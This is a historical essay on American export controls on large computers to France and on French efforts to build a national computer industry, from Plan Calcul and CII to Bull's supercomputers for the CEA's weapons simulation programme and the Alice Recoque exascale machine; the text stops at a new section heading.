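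Kissinger still hoped to get something in return for approving the computer. He advised Ford to announce the approval only after satisfactory talks with Giscard, as part of a wider exchange in which France might help tighten the guidelines on nuclear exports. But when Giscard brought up the spread of nuclear technology at their meeting on 17 May, Ford suggested that they discuss it further the next day, and he told Giscard about the computer before the meeting ended. Ford therefore gave up whatever leverage the approval offered before the main discussion of exports began.

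This probably made little difference. A buyer will not concede much to end an embargo that does it little harm, and Kissinger had just told Ford that this one would slow the French only somewhat. Two years earlier, he had also encouraged the French to expect the machine, so a large new condition would have looked like bad faith. France did announce in December 1976 that it would sell no more reprocessing plants, but Ford had approved the computer seven months before, and the United States had been pressing France on the subject in other ways. The computer may have added some goodwill. The outcome is hard to call compliance, because France kept its weapons programme and never signed the treaty, while the United States made an exception to its own policy.

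### Whether the 7600 arrived

No published document records the delivery of a CDC 7600 to the DAM. Amouyal's history lists one among the machines the CEA acquired for civil and military research, but the history ends in 1972, so that 7600 was probably an earlier one bought for the civil branches.

A better clue is a recollection published by LESIA, a laboratory of the Paris Observatory, in which a scientist who did military service at the DAM in 1980–81 remembers that it had Control Data supercomputers. The scientist doesn't give a model number. But France very probably got its 7600, or something close to it, since Ford had approved the sale, France had wanted the machine for at least two years, and the DAM had large Control Data computers five years later.

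### The Cray computers of 1982

Six years later American officials were again holding up computer exports to France, because of French trade with the Soviet Union. The papers in the Reagan Library's *France (12/16/1982-12/31/1982)* concern the MT-20, a digital telephone exchange that France had contracted to supply to the Soviets. Washington wanted to keep production technology and American components out of the deal. In May 1982 it agreed to sell France a Cray-1, apparently for nuclear weapons research, if France renegotiated the contract.

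This condition had more success than the ones officials had considered for the 7600. France renegotiated, and in October it told Washington that no sensitive technology or American parts would go to the Soviet Union. The Defense Department's experts found the answers too vague and doubted them. But the Americans had asked for something specific and limited before agreeing to the sale, and the French defence ministry shared their view of the MT-20.

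The Defense Department then tried the same thing with computers that had nothing to do with weapons. CISI, a computing bureau that grew out of the civil CEA's computer division, had ordered two more Crays, one for universities and one for a mixture of customers. Control Data wanted to install a Cyber 205, worth $6.2 million, at its own data centre in Paris for work such as weather forecasting and seismic exploration. Defense officials wanted to hold back the Crays until January 1983, when Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger was to meet his French counterpart, Charles Hernu, and could press him about the MT-20.

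White House staff doubted that this would work. On 23 December Dennis Blair, Gus Weiss and Don Fortier advised William Clark, Reagan's national security adviser, that the leverage was "not enough to make a significant difference". They expected France to go ahead with the contract as it stood. They also saw no legal basis for withholding the machines indefinitely, since the buyers wanted them for unclassified work. They said Clark could put real pressure on France by slowing or stopping part of the nuclear cooperation programme. Weiss and Fortier were still willing to hold the licences into January on the slim chance of progress, while Blair would have issued them at once.

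Their doubts resembled those of Lodal and Sonnenfeldt in 1975, but American manufacturers now also faced Japanese competition. John Rollwagen, the head of Cray Research, had written to Clark on 30 November that Fujitsu, working through the German company Siemens, was offering French customers early delivery and a guarantee against export licence delays. He added that the French government had begun its own supercomputer project that year, partly because it could not rely on American supply. Rollwagen wanted his licences, so he had reason to exaggerate, but the White House staff also thought the American lead was shrinking.

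In the 1960s Washington could deny France the largest computers more or less alone, but now it needed Japan to hold back as well. On 14 December Stephen Bryen of the Defense Department asked a Japanese foreign ministry official in Tokyo to have his government move slowly on any Fujitsu sale to France. Bryen had not cleared the request with the State Department, which wanted to tell the Japanese that he had acted without instructions. Blair thought that neither the request nor a retraction would matter much, because the Japanese already knew about the American licensing delays and were using them to sell their own machines.

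The decision was muddled. Clark approved the licences shortly before Christmas, then suspended them after Richard Perle, an assistant secretary of defense, protested. Because of a misunderstanding in the White House, the Commerce Department then told both companies they had approval, and had to stop the licences the next morning. The staff complained to Clark that no one had been in charge.

The White House approved all three machines on 2 February 1983, two weeks after Hernu was due to meet Weinberger. The one-sentence memorandum approving them mentions no French concession. Control Data had warned that it would lose a French tax credit of $926,500 if it did not have its licence by the end of December, and the approval came a month after that deadline.

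If Rollwagen was right about the French supercomputer project, the delays had caused some resentment in the sense used here, because France was spending money on a supplier that Washington could not cut off. French nuclear scientists still kept buying American machines. TOP500, a ranking of the world's fastest computers, lists a Cray that the CEA installed in 1987. According to CEA's *TERA*, Hewlett-Packard built the supercomputer that the DAM installed in 2001 to design weapons without testing them.

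## Plan Calcul: the attempt to build a French computer industry

While the US government was deciding which French laboratories could have the largest American computers, the French government was trying to create a computer maker of its own. On 19 July 1966 a small council of ministers approved Plan Calcul, and by the end of the year the Compagnie Internationale pour l'Informatique (CII) existed to carry it out. The plan's dates and contents both suggest that the American refusal to export the Control Data 6600, which had inflamed French opinion that May, was only a secondary cause.

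### Why France wanted a computer industry

In 1962 the French planning system's standing committee on electronics proposed general support for computing as a new national priority, according to Mounier-Kuhn's *Les périphériques, un objet central*. The name "Plan Calcul" was already in use in 1964. Even if Washington refused the licence in May 1965, the earlier of the two dates historians give, French officials had been working towards a plan for three years.

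The decline of the Compagnie des Machines Bull, the main French maker of computers and punched-card equipment, made the matter urgent. In late 1959 IBM announced the 1401, a business computer with a printer that produced 600 lines a minute, and received a flood of orders. Bull's position worsened, but the company hid this with a show of optimism until 1963. Officials then improvised. The Ministry of Industry favoured a rescue plan called 4 Axes, which gave leading roles to Bull and a much smaller computer firm, the Société d'Électronique et d'Automatisme (SEA). The ministry was also willing to let the American company General Electric take a limited stake in Bull. The research administrations soon replaced this plan with another, Hexagone, under the electronics group CSF. Mounier-Kuhn thinks these manoeuvres weakened Bull further. In the spring of 1964 Bull dropped out and came under General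 Electric's control.

The sale left France without a large French-owned computer maker. Chauty (1974), in *Recherche scientifique, énergie atomique et informatique*, a report for the French Senate, regretted that the state had not made an earlier, smaller effort to save Bull. By his account, Bull had controlled half the French market. Its main rival in France was IBM, so after the sale American companies supplied most of the country's computers.

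De Gaulle objected to the dependence itself, even though IBM brought France jobs and exports. By the early 1970s the company employed 7,500 people in its French factories and laboratory, and its French subsidiary was the country's eighth-largest exporter. *Plan Calcul* (Kuo, 2022), a history based on the programme's archives, places the plan within de Gaulle's Cold War foreign policy, which also produced the national nuclear force and the withdrawal from NATO's commands. This policy explains why the president involved himself in the ownership of a computer company. But it was already several years old by 1964, and it took the loss of Bull to turn it into a large computer programme.

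The plan's leaders had links to the nuclear programme as well as to industrial policy. Robert Galley, its first head, had worked on the Pierrelatte uranium plant at the CEA, so he probably understood what the refusal meant to the weapons designers. Maurice Allègre, who ran the plan from 1968 to 1974, puts industry first. In an interview with The European Scientist, *Il y a des leçons à tirer du Plan Calcul*, he explains the plan by the strategic importance of computing and IBM's dominance, and does not mention the 6600. He does name Michel Debré as one of the plan's driving forces. Debré was also the minister who negotiated the compromise over the embargo, so even those mainly concerned with industry must have been well aware of the refusal.

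Allègre is defending his own work, so his account needs checking. Pierre Audoin, main author of the report that first set out the plan, also published an account. Mounier-Kuhn warns that Audoin's account reproduces a 1974 official report, a political text written to show that the plan had met its aims.

The plan's contents support Allègre. Mounier-Kuhn summarises its objective as a medium range of business computers, and calls its project for a very large computer "very vague". A government responding mainly to the embargo would have started with the large computer. France also went ahead with the plan after October 1966, when Washington agreed to let the civil branches of the CEA buy the largest American machines, although that agreement made the embargo less of a reason to continue.

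West Germany had no nuclear weapons programme for Washington to obstruct, yet it still gave Siemens large subsidies to make computers. In his history *Informatique non américaine*, Boucher, an armaments engineer who had promoted Plan Calcul, dates the German government's interest to about 1967. He thinks the Bull affair and the French plan had alarmed the Germans. If he is right, their decision was not wholly independent of France's experience, but the German case still shows that a government could want a national computer maker even if Washington had never refused it a computer.

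The refusal probably made the French plan more urgent and easier to defend to de Gaulle, and it brought the CEA's needs into the discussion. Without the refusal, France would very likely still have had a Plan Calcul, though perhaps one without a very large computer.

### A French company with American designs

A new government office of about forty people, the Délégation à l'informatique, supervised Plan Calcul. But Kuo writes that the government hoped to avoid an "arsenal system", in which the state finances an industry, directs it and buys what it makes. CII was therefore a private company, formed from SEA and the Compagnie Européenne d'Automatisme Électronique (CAE). Two large electrical and electronics groups, Thomson-CSF and the Compagnie Générale d'Électricité (CGE), eventually together held most of its shares. SEA had designed inventive computers but preferred to leave mass production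 to subcontractors. CAE had worked on projects for the French nuclear force. It had also bought technology from American companies, mainly TRW, according to Patstec, a French programme that preserves scientific heritage.

Officials excluded Bull from the plan because they now thought of it as American, even though it had more experience and a better sales network than either firm. The government evidently had to defend this decision, since the files Kuo used include a note on why it had not chosen Bull-General Electric to lead the plan.

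CII's first computers, including the 10070, were based on American designs licensed from Scientific Data Systems (SDS), a Californian company. Licensing was a sensible way to start because it gave CII something to sell while its engineers developed their own models, but it did little for independence in the short run. The United States could in principle have blocked the transfer of SDS's designs, as it had blocked the 6600. It presumably allowed the transfer because it was not worried about computers of this size.

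CII was also short of French peripherals (disks, tape drives, printers and screens). In October 1966 Thomson and the Compagnie des Compteurs founded a joint subsidiary, SPERAC, to make them. The state promised it 81.5 million francs in subsidies for 1967 to 1971 and another 18 million in research contracts. By 1968 SPERAC was doing half the business it had forecast, and its staff found that belonging to Plan Calcul put customers off. Its first important products appeared only in 1969. They were either unreliable or unsuited to CII's computers, and SPERAC fell back on selling to Romania. CII absorbed it in April 1970, after it had cost French taxpayers 50 million francs. Many witnesses told Mounier-Kuhn that the parent companies had mainly used SPERAC to unload loss-making activities.

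In the meantime CII, which was supposed to make France independent, bought its disks from Control Data, the maker of the 6600 that France had been refused. Control Data's factory in Minneapolis had production lines reserved for particular customers and marked with their names, including one for CII.

CII also made some of its clearest progress in disks. Around 1970 it went from only buying them to improving a Control Data model under licence, which went into production in 1973. By the mid-1970s its own research had led to high-quality disks. So the plan produced some capability, but in a part of the business unrelated to the embargo.

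### The very large computer

The P4, a very large computer meant to take the place of the 6600, is the best test of whether the refusal produced a substitute. French officials were taking the idea seriously by the spring of 1966. The CEA set out its position on computers in a paper of 26 April, and a note on the problem of the "very large computer" followed on 2 May (both cited in Kuo). These documents suggest that the CEA already knew it could not count on a 6600, which fits a refusal in 1965 slightly better than one in May 1966.

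CII never built the P4. The latest documents Kuo cites on the P4 are a confidential defence document from December 1967 and the secret minutes of a ministerial committee from March 1968, so the government probably set the project aside around then.

The compromise with Washington had removed the main customer for a French machine. The civil branches of the CEA received their 6600 in October 1967, long before CII could have designed anything like it. After that, only the DAM needed a French machine because it could not get an American one. The DAM was an important customer, but it was not enough to support a computer maker on its own.

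The project was also far beyond what CII could do. The next computer down in the plan was the P3, which CII sold as the Iris 80. Mounier-Kuhn puts it at the level of the IBM 360/60, well below the 360/91 that the CEA was buying. CII would have had to go from licensed American designs to building some of the most advanced computers in the world within a few years, while trying to establish itself in business computing.

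The P4 would have sold badly even if its development had succeeded. In 1969 France had seven computers from Control Data's 6000 series. If the government had made the buyers of all seven wait for the P4, CII could have spread the development cost over only seven sales. Foreign buyers had no reason to wait, since they could buy a 6600 immediately.

Germany's experience suggests that large computers were hard to develop profitably. Telefunken built a large scientific computer, the TR 440, which Boucher calls a total failure, and the German government had to arrange for Siemens to take over the business. Siemens decided not to develop very large machines, because it had no chance of recovering the cost. It later imported Fujitsu's for the few customers who wanted them.

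Several European countries working together might have succeeded. In August 1965, French officials wrote a secret paper on cooperating with Britain. Mounier-Kuhn notes that the idea of a European supercomputer kept coming back.

The refusal therefore didn't give France a substitute for the 6600, partly because Washington soon stopped refusing most of the potential buyers. A complete embargo lasting into the 1970s might have kept work on the P4 going, at great expense and with no certainty of a working machine. Instead, when the DAM wanted a more powerful computer in 1974, France ordered a CDC 7600.

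### Selling computers to the state

CII had some success with smaller machines, but it came slowly. The state was supposed to help by favoring CII's computers in its own purchases, but two cases in 1968 suggest that this took some work. In May the Ministry of Equipment was choosing a central computer. The government was also choosing computers for air traffic control, which has more reason than most services to want proven equipment because it keeps aircraft apart. The Délégation took up both cases, and it was still producing papers on air traffic control in September, two months after the transport ministry had written to it about the matter.

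Other departments had ordinary commercial reasons to hesitate. Mounier-Kuhn notes that CII's models were incompatible with one another, which Audoin's official history leaves out. A department that outgrew one CII computer might have to rewrite its programs for the next. IBM had designed its 360 series so that customers could move to a larger model and keep their software. Only a strong preference for French suppliers would outweigh that advantage.

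Lasting resentment over the refusal should have made French buyers willing to accept worse equipment from a French supplier. The central government did subsidise one, but the defence ministry firmly opposed giving SPERAC any preference for peripherals, because it was already paying other French companies to develop similar equipment.

Kuo concludes that the government ended up with the arsenal it had hoped to avoid. It had become the plan's funder, entrepreneur and customer, and a programme meant to create an industry shrank to one that supplied the state. CII's early sales support this conclusion, since Chauty reports that public administrations at first made up 80 to 90 percent of the company's clientele.

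Chauty's later figures fit that account less well. By 1974 public administrations made up only half of CII's customers. CII's machines were about 12 percent of the computers installed in France, behind IBM's 56 percent and Honeywell Bull's 15. (Honeywell had taken over General Electric's place in Bull in 1970.) But CII accounted for 23 percent of the computers delivered in 1973, ahead of Honeywell Bull and behind only IBM, which had nearly half. Deliveries reflect a company's current performance better than installed machines, many of which were sold years before. CII's turnover rose from 820 million francs in 1972 to 1,200 million in 1973 and almost 1,400 million in 1974.

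Some of this growth may have come from Siemens's computer business in France, which CII took over under an agreement of January 1972. Chauty does not separate this from CII's own growth. CII was also far from able to do without public money. It received 186 million francs in 1972 (about 23 percent of its turnover), 177 million in 1973 (about 15 percent) and 269 million in 1974 (about 19 percent). Its dependence on this money fell in 1973 but grew again in 1974, although Chauty saw the company gaining financial independence.

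Kuo's explanation fits CII's early years well. By 1974 CII was finding private customers, and it might have found more.

### Unidata

By the early 1970s hardly anyone in the French government thought France could support a computer maker alone. Chauty reports that most experts believed a company needed at least 10 percent of world sales to survive. Allègre says he and his colleagues had always expected to need a European agreement. CII first allied with Siemens, and the Dutch company Philips joined them in July 1973. The three called their alliance Unidata and agreed to design a common range of computers. They soon announced the first model, the 7720.

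Chauty put Unidata's share at no more than 4 percent of the world market, or 10 percent of the European one, so it would have needed two and a half times that share to reach the supposed minimum. Unidata was also an association of three separate companies. Chauty's committee wanted them to merge completely and then take on an American partner, since the alternative seemed to be endless subsidies. Plan Calcul had been meant to secure national independence, so the proposal for an American partner shows how far French opinion had moved since 1966.

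The partners did not work well together. Boucher says that Philips ruined the project by caring more about using the Unidata name than about keeping to the specifications. In *Témoignage de Ferdinand de Wasseige* (2026), de Wasseige, an engineer at Philips's Belgian subsidiary, recalls asking for a transfer to its computer design office because the work there seemed more modern.

Thomson-CSF and CGE held their CII shares through a joint company, so when they fell out, their quarrel paralysed CII's board. Allègre accuses CGE's head, Ambroise Roux, of undermining CII in order to weaken Thomson. The government was also losing interest. Under the Unidata agreements it was to increase its support from 1975 to 1978, but it only renewed the 1974 funding. In September 1974, a few months after Valéry Giscard d'Estaing became president, it abolished the Délégation. That autumn, Chauty wrote that France's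 partners doubted its will to continue.

### The merger with Honeywell Bull

On 12 May 1975 the industry minister, Michel d'Ornano, announced that CII would merge with Honeywell Bull. Time magazine, reporting the decision that year, called the old policy a "chimera". France withdrew from Unidata, and CII merged with a company that the government had excluded from Plan Calcul because it was American.

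The government presented the merger as a way of keeping its independence. According to the French Sénat's opinion on the 1976 budget, the state and CGE would buy 19 percent of Honeywell Bull from Honeywell, and a French holding company would own 53 percent of the merged firm, CII-Honeywell Bull. D'Ornano argued that CII would have been a junior partner to Siemens and Philips, whereas the new company would be French-run and twice the size of its German counterpart. It would also pass the 10 percent threshold, since the group had 11 percent of the market. All three members of Unidata together had only 4 percent, so the 11 percent figure can hardly be right unless it includes Honeywell's American sales, which would mean that France passed the threshold by counting its American partner.

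French control was also less complete than you would expect from a 53 percent stake. A joint committee would advise CII-Honeywell Bull and Honeywell's own computer company on what each should make, and the company with the larger turnover would have the majority on the committee. The committee could only make recommendations, but the Sénat thought the French company's independence would depend largely on them.

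The merger was to cost the state 2,340 million francs, nearly four times the public money that CII had received from 1972 to 1974. The state was to pay 125 million for its shares, 1,200 million in operating subsidies over four years, 765 million to cover CII's accounts until the merger took effect in March 1976, and 250 million to finish developing CII's large X4 computer. The 765 million counts especially against the view that CII was on its way to success, because it is more than half of a year's turnover. Some of it may reflect the disorder of the last year, but a healthy company would not have needed it.

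The public sector would also order 4,000 million francs' worth of computers from the new company, CII-Honeywell Bull. If orders fell short, the state would pay 55 percent of the missing amount to cover the company's fixed costs. If they exceeded the forecast, it would cut the subsidy so that the company kept only 45 percent of the extra. The state thus remained both financier and customer, the pattern Kuo describes, but the company was now partly American-owned.

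The Sénat's economic affairs committee blamed the government for listening to badly informed officials, neglecting the commercial side and wasting considerable sums. A year earlier, in Chauty's report, the same committee had said that the plan had given France a sound technical tool and reduced its dependence on foreigners. CII could make respectable computers but had never sold enough of them, which helps reconcile the two verdicts. Despite its criticisms, the committee thought that the new company's prospects justified the expense, and it warned the government against narrow nationalism.

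Allègre has never accepted that the plan failed. He told The European Scientist that it was "sabotaged" just as it was succeeding, and that Giscard, CGE and the industry ministry had kept their negotiations with Honeywell secret from CII, the Germans and him. He admits that CII would have needed public money for much longer, but thinks the state probably spent more on Honeywell Bull than Unidata would have cost.

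Jacques Stern, who later ran Bull, took the opposite view. The website Colidre quotes him as calling Unidata a mad idea from people who knew nothing about running a business, and saying the merger was the only viable solution. He says he personally intervened in favour of the merger, so he has as much to defend as Allègre.

Siemens's later record is better evidence than either man's memory. The company dropped the Unidata name, kept the architecture and carried on alone. At the start of 1980 it had about 17 percent by value of the computers installed in West Germany, second to IBM, and Boucher says its larger machines held a stable share of the market for years. This suggests that Unidata's technology was sound and a company could survive with less than a tenth of world sales. But Siemens was rich and had a patient government behind it. Boucher mentions talk of 1,600 million marks of German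 aid between 1976 and 1980, or at least 3,000 million francs. France would not have saved money by staying in Unidata if it had paid on that scale.

Unidata might well have given France a lasting share in a European computer industry, but Giscard's government did not want to pay for it. Kuo's and Allègre's explanations are compatible to that extent. Years of relying on the state had left CII unable to survive a president who lost interest in it, and Giscard lost interest just when CII had begun to find other customers. The United States plays little part in either explanation. Washington had licensed the civil 6600 nine years before the merger took effect, and neither Allègre's account nor the Sénat's suggests that it pressed France to give up.

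The remaining bitterness is mostly between Europeans. Allègre recalls that the Germans resented France's withdrawal for years. *Témoignage de Georges Goeman* (Goeman, 2026) appears alongside de Wasseige's recollections in a book whose subtitle calls 1975 the scuttling of European computing, implying that Europeans destroyed it themselves.

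## What remained of French computing after Plan Calcul

When CII merged with Honeywell Bull in 1976, France gave up the company it had created to make its own computers. Fifty years later, the French state owns a computer maker again, and the DAM designs weapons on that company's supercomputers. A country can have good laboratories without being able to build large computers or make the processors inside them. France kept its laboratories, lost and later recovered the ability to build the largest machines, and still depends on American companies for the main processors. Its present position is therefore not simply a delayed result of Plan Calcul or of the American refusal.

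### The laboratories and the engineers

Plan Calcul created IRIA, a public institute for computing research. It opened in 1967 at Rocquencourt, near Versailles, on a site that NATO's military headquarters had just left because de Gaulle had withdrawn France from the alliance's military command. In the 1970s its researchers built Cyclades, an experimental computer network whose design influenced the internet. The institute outlived CII and is now Inria, France's national institute for computer science. Its strength is in mathematics and software, and it has only a small part in running the country's largest machines. It owns 1 percent of GENCI, the public company that provides supercomputers for French research, compared with the CEA's 20 percent, according to GENCI's *Paving the path to Alice Recoque* (2026).

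LETI, the CEA's electronics laboratory in Grenoble, also dates from 1967. It owed at least as much to the CEA's own work on electronics for nuclear research as to Plan Calcul, so France might well have had it without the plan. In 1972 LETI helped set up EFCIS to make integrated circuits. Thomson later absorbed EFCIS and Sescosem, a chip company that Bull's corporate history lists as another creation of the plan. In 1987 Thomson merged its chip business with an Italian company to form what is now STMicroelectronics. France therefore kept a chip industry, but it makes components for products such as cars and industrial equipment, not the fast processors that supercomputers need.

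Many of the engineers stayed in the industry as their employers merged. Alice Recoque, for example, designed small computers at SEA, led the development of the Mitra 15 minicomputer at CII, and later worked on artificial intelligence at Bull. One career is not enough to estimate how many of CII's people remained, but hers shows that knowledge could survive the company.

### Bull changes hands

The government nationalised CII-Honeywell Bull in 1982, six years after paying heavily for the merger, and renamed it Bull. The company then gradually took control of its American partner's computer business. In 1987 it formed a joint subsidiary for that business with Honeywell and the Japanese company NEC, and two years later it held 65.1 percent. By its own account, Bull was then the leading European computer manufacturer, with 45,000 employees and Europe's largest computer factory, at Angers in western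 France.

The factory opened in the early 1960s, before Plan Calcul, and belonged in turn to companies controlled by General Electric and Honeywell. Officials had excluded the firm it came from from the plan for being too American, but the factory was the main industrial asset that survived, and France now builds its supercomputers there.

Bull lost a lot of money in the early 1990s, and the state put in more capital before it began selling its shares in the mid-1990s. The French computer services company Atos bought Bull in 2014 and later placed its supercomputer business under the Eviden brand.

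National ownership did not preserve the ability France had wanted in 1966. CEA's *Tera La saga des supercalculateurs*, a history of the DAM's recent machines, reports that no European manufacturer was selling supercomputers at the start of the 2000s. It describes Bull's work for the DAM as a return to scientific computing. If Bull had to return to the field, its capability was hardly durable in the sense used here, and whatever CII had learned about large machines had not kept France in the supercomputer market.

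### The DAM's own computers

President Jacques Chirac ended French nuclear testing for good in January 1996. The DAM still had to guarantee that new warheads would work, so it began a simulation programme to calculate how they would behave and check the results against data from old tests and new laboratory experiments. CEA's *Les 20 ans du programme Simulation* (2016) puts the public investment at about 7 billion euros over twenty years, which covered a very large laser and an X-ray installation as well as computers. Planners estimated that computing power had to grow 10,000-fold in ten years, far more than better chips alone would provide.

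The first computer in the series, Tera-1, was entirely foreign. CEA's *Computing centres machines* lists HP as its maker, while the longer history describes Compaq equipment. The names differ because HP took over Compaq in 2002. The next four machines in the table all came from Bull. Speeds are in teraflops, or trillions of operations a second.

| Machine | Installed | Speed | Builder | Processors | Network between them |
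|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tera-1 | 2001 | 5 | Compaq/HP (United States) | Compaq Alpha (United States) | Quadrics (Britain) |
| Tera-10 | 2005 | 60 | Bull (France) | Intel Itanium (United States) | Quadrics (Britain) |
| Tera-100 | 2010 | 1,250 | Bull (France) | Intel Xeon (United States) | Mellanox (Israel and United States) |
| Tera-1000-2 | 2017 | 25,000 | Atos/Bull (France) | Intel Xeon Phi (United States) | BXI (France) |
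| EXA1 | 2021 | 35,000 | Atos/Bull (France) | AMD (United States) | BXI (France) |

The figures for EXA1's date and speed come from CEA's *Defence computing facilities*, and TOP500 lists its processors and network.

EXA1 is 7,000 times as fast as Tera-1, but the speeds are a poor measure of French capability. Tera-1000-2 was 5,000 times as fast as Tera-1 with only about three times as many processors (8,004, up from 2,560), so each processor was about 1,600 times as fast. American companies designed the processors in both machines, so most of the increase came from progress in American chips.

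Bull's contribution was to make thousands of processors work on one calculation. In a weapons simulation, each processor handles part of the mesh and must keep exchanging results with the others, so a slow network leaves expensive processors idle. The network can account for as much as 30 percent of a supercomputer's cost. According to CEA, until a few years before Tera-1000 the very few organisations that could design such a network were all in the United States, Japan and China. Bull's network, BXI, uses one specially designed chip to connect each computing node to the network and another to direct messages through it. So French engineers design some of the chips in these supercomputers, though not the ones that do the arithmetic.

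France's share of the technology was the assembly of the machine in 2005, and by 2017 it had grown to include the network. The pace has disappointed the CEA, which once expected EXA1 to reach an exaflop (a million teraflops) by 2020. The machine arrived in December 2021 with about a thirtieth of that speed.

### Why the DAM turned to Bull

The best evidence for a link with the old refusals is the CEA's own explanation. The CEA says that in the early 2000s the DAM encouraged Bull to resume designing scientific computers so that the American manufacturers would have at least one credible competitor. It adds that the United States had embargoed those manufacturers' machines several times. The DAM and Bull built a prototype in 2003 and 2004, and Bull then won the competition to supply Tera-10.

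This shows that people at the CEA remembered the embargoes, but not how much the memory affected the decision. The account dates from about fifteen years later, when European governments had become keen on technological sovereignty. It also does not specify which embargoes, which could include the delays of 1982 as well as the refusal of the 1960s. Any large buyer also wants more than one bidder, if only to get a better price.

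The CEA went on buying American computers in the 1980s, and the DAM experimented with two Cray models from 1993 before it bought Tera-1. This timing is the main reason to doubt that the refusal of the 6600 left the DAM determined to avoid American suppliers. If it had, the DAM should have turned to a French supplier in the 1970s or 1980s, when the memory was fresh. Over that period it behaved as if the quality of a machine mattered more than whether it was French.

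The end of nuclear testing explains the timing much better. While France could still test, warhead designers could partly make up for a late computer with another explosion. After 1996 they could not guarantee a new warhead without computers. The CEA sized Tera-10 for the warhead carried by French aircraft and Tera-100 for the one carried by submarines, so the weapons programme set the date and power of each machine.

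It also created the steady demand that CII had lacked. The DAM replaces its supercomputer every four or five years, and it paid for much of the research behind the new machines through multi-year agreements with Bull. The CEA recognised that its orders alone could not support a manufacturer, so it asked for designs that Bull could also sell to universities and companies. By the CEA's figures, Atos had 8 percent of the world market for such machines by about 2020. In June 2026, Bull (2026) counted 59 of its systems among the 500 fastest in the world.

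A change in technology also helped. The builders of the 6600 had to design almost everything in it, including the processor. By 2000 a company could build a supercomputer by connecting thousands of server processors bought from Intel. Without this change, the DAM might not have found the French supplier it needed. The change also made the revival dependent on American chips from the start.

Jacques-Charles Lafoucrière, who joined the DAM in 1990 and later ran its supercomputer projects, gives a more practical reason. Tera-1 ran on the manufacturer's proprietary software, so his staff could not inspect it or fix it themselves when something went wrong. For the next machine, they decided to take part in the design and use open-source software. An American supplier with open software could in principle have met this complaint about dependence.

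Like France, Britain had to maintain its warheads by calculation after its last test, in 1991, but it did not build up a national supercomputer maker, so the end of testing was not enough by itself to produce one. The American refusals may explain the difference, since Washington had not treated Britain as it had treated France. But Britain also worked closely with the American weapons laboratories, and France liked to buy defence equipment at home even where nobody had refused it anything. The CEA estimates that 70 percent of the simulation budget went back to French industry.

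The end of testing probably explains why the revival happened when it did and why it lasted. The refusals may have helped the DAM justify choosing a French company. They made an interruption of American supplies easy to imagine, and one would have mattered far more after 1996 than in 1966.

The most useful documents for testing this judgement would be the CEA's internal papers from about 1999 to 2003, which should show whether officials worried about American licences or mainly about prices and software. The bids for Tera-10 would be almost as useful. If the DAM knowingly paid more for Bull's machine, or accepted a slower one, because it feared another refusal, that would be resentment as defined here. If Bull simply made the best offer, the old embargoes need not have affected the award. Evidence of a serious plan for a French supplier before 1991, when the DAM began preparing for limits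 on testing, would also support the refusals as an explanation. The first place to look for it is the French supercomputer project that Rollwagen mentioned in 1982, especially if its engineers or designs later reached Bull.

### The state buys the company again

By 2024 the threat to Bull came from the debts of its owner, Atos, which was selling assets to reduce them. The government did not want to lose control of the company that built the DAM's computers. Fortune (2025) quotes the finance minister, Eric Lombard, as saying that the state had to ensure the "continuity and development of the country's most strategic industrial capabilities".

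Atos and the French state signed an agreement for the sale of Bull on 31 July 2025 and completed it on 31 March 2026, making the state Bull's only shareholder. Atos (2026) put the value at up to 404 million euros, of which 104 million depended on later conditions. Even the full price is less than seven months of Bull's revenue, which was about 720 million euros in 2025. Bull is clearly a much smaller company than it was in the late 1980s, with just over 3,000 employees compared with 45,000 then, although these figures exaggerate its decline because Atos kept other businesses that had once belonged to Bull.

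AFP's *French state buys nuclear supercomputer firm* (2026) connects the purchase of Bull with the company's work on nuclear weapons and with European worries about relations with the United States. Those worries may have made the decision more popular, but the purchase is weak evidence that France still resented the refusal of the 1960s. Atos needed money, and Bull would have needed a new owner even if relations with Washington had been excellent.

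Bull's ability to build supercomputers has outlasted the American embargo and the subsidies of the 1970s, and the company has customers abroad. But Bull has not shown that it can do without the French state, which nationalised it in 1982, financed much of its return to supercomputers and has now bought it again.

Bull had a full order book when its new owner took over. *EuroHPC selects Bull to lead €387m Lumi-AI supercomputer contract* (Kelly, 2026) describes the company's first major deal since the purchase, for a machine in Finland. In October 2026 Bull opened an 80-million-euro production building at Angers, doubling the capacity of its factory there. *"On ne pouvait pas décaler", comment Bull a reconstruit son usine* (Boero, 2026) calls it the only supercomputer factory in Europe.

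### Alice Recoque

Bull's largest French project is a civil supercomputer named after Alice Recoque. The customer is the European High Performance Computing Joint Undertaking (EuroHPC JU), through which the European Union and participating countries buy supercomputers together. EuroHPC JU's *Contract Signed for Alice Recoque, Europe's New Exascale Supercomputer* (2025) announced the order on 18 November 2025, when Bull was still part of Atos. The machine should exceed one exaflop, almost thirty times the speed of EXA1.

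The budget for purchase, installation and maintenance is 354.8 million euros. EuroHPC pays half, and France, the Netherlands and Greece pay the rest. GENCI's higher figure of 554 million euros covers the whole project over five years of operation.

Installation of Alice Recoque was due to begin in 2026, and CEA's *Exascale computing and Alice Recoque at TGCC* describes it as under way. In July GENCI expected the machine to start work in the second half of 2027. On 16 November EuroHPC JU's *EuroHPC supercomputers confirm Europe's strong position in global rankings* (2026) still gave the date as 2027. Leroy's *Bull fabrique les supercalculateurs qui feront tourner l'IA de demain* (2026) reported from Angers the same day that the factory had to produce 94 racks for the machine and that its workers were fitting processors from the American companies Nvidia and AMD.

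AMD supplies the main processors for Alice Recoque, including the graphics processors that do most of the heavy calculation. Bull supplies the racks and a new version of its BXI network. A separate, smaller section will use Rhea2, a processor from the French company SiPearl, for users who want European technology. SiPearl had not finished the chip when EuroHPC placed the order, according to Techzine's *AMD and Eviden to build European exascale supercomputer*. Rhea2 also depends on foreign companies. It uses technology from the British company Arm, and a non-European manufacturer will almost certainly have to produce it, because no European company makes chips that advanced.

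The machine is for civil research, but it stands at Bruyères-le-Châtel, south of Paris, on the site of the DAM, the CEA's weapons branch. CEA's *News 2026* (2026) says that DAM teams operate the supercomputers there. The compromise of 1966 was meant to keep the DAM away from the CEA's civil computers, but it now runs them as well as its own, and both use American processors.

If the United States refused to supply those processors, Bull would still know how to build and cool a supercomputer, connect its parts and write much of its software. The machines already installed would keep running, though Leroy gives their working life as only five to seven years. Bull would have no comparable processor for the next generation. It can protect itself against losing one supplier by switching between Intel, AMD and Nvidia, but the American government can stop all three from selling to France.

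## Later supercomputer controls: allies as enforcers and India as a target

During the Cold War the American government also wanted to stop British and French companies from selling computers to the Soviet Union, which was harder than controlling American manufacturers. By the late 1960s Britain and France had their own computer makers, and the Soviet Union was eager to buy. The United States therefore needed its allies to apply its rules. Its two main ways of getting them to do so were a veto in CoCom and a legal claim over goods that contained American parts.

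### The veto and the American parts

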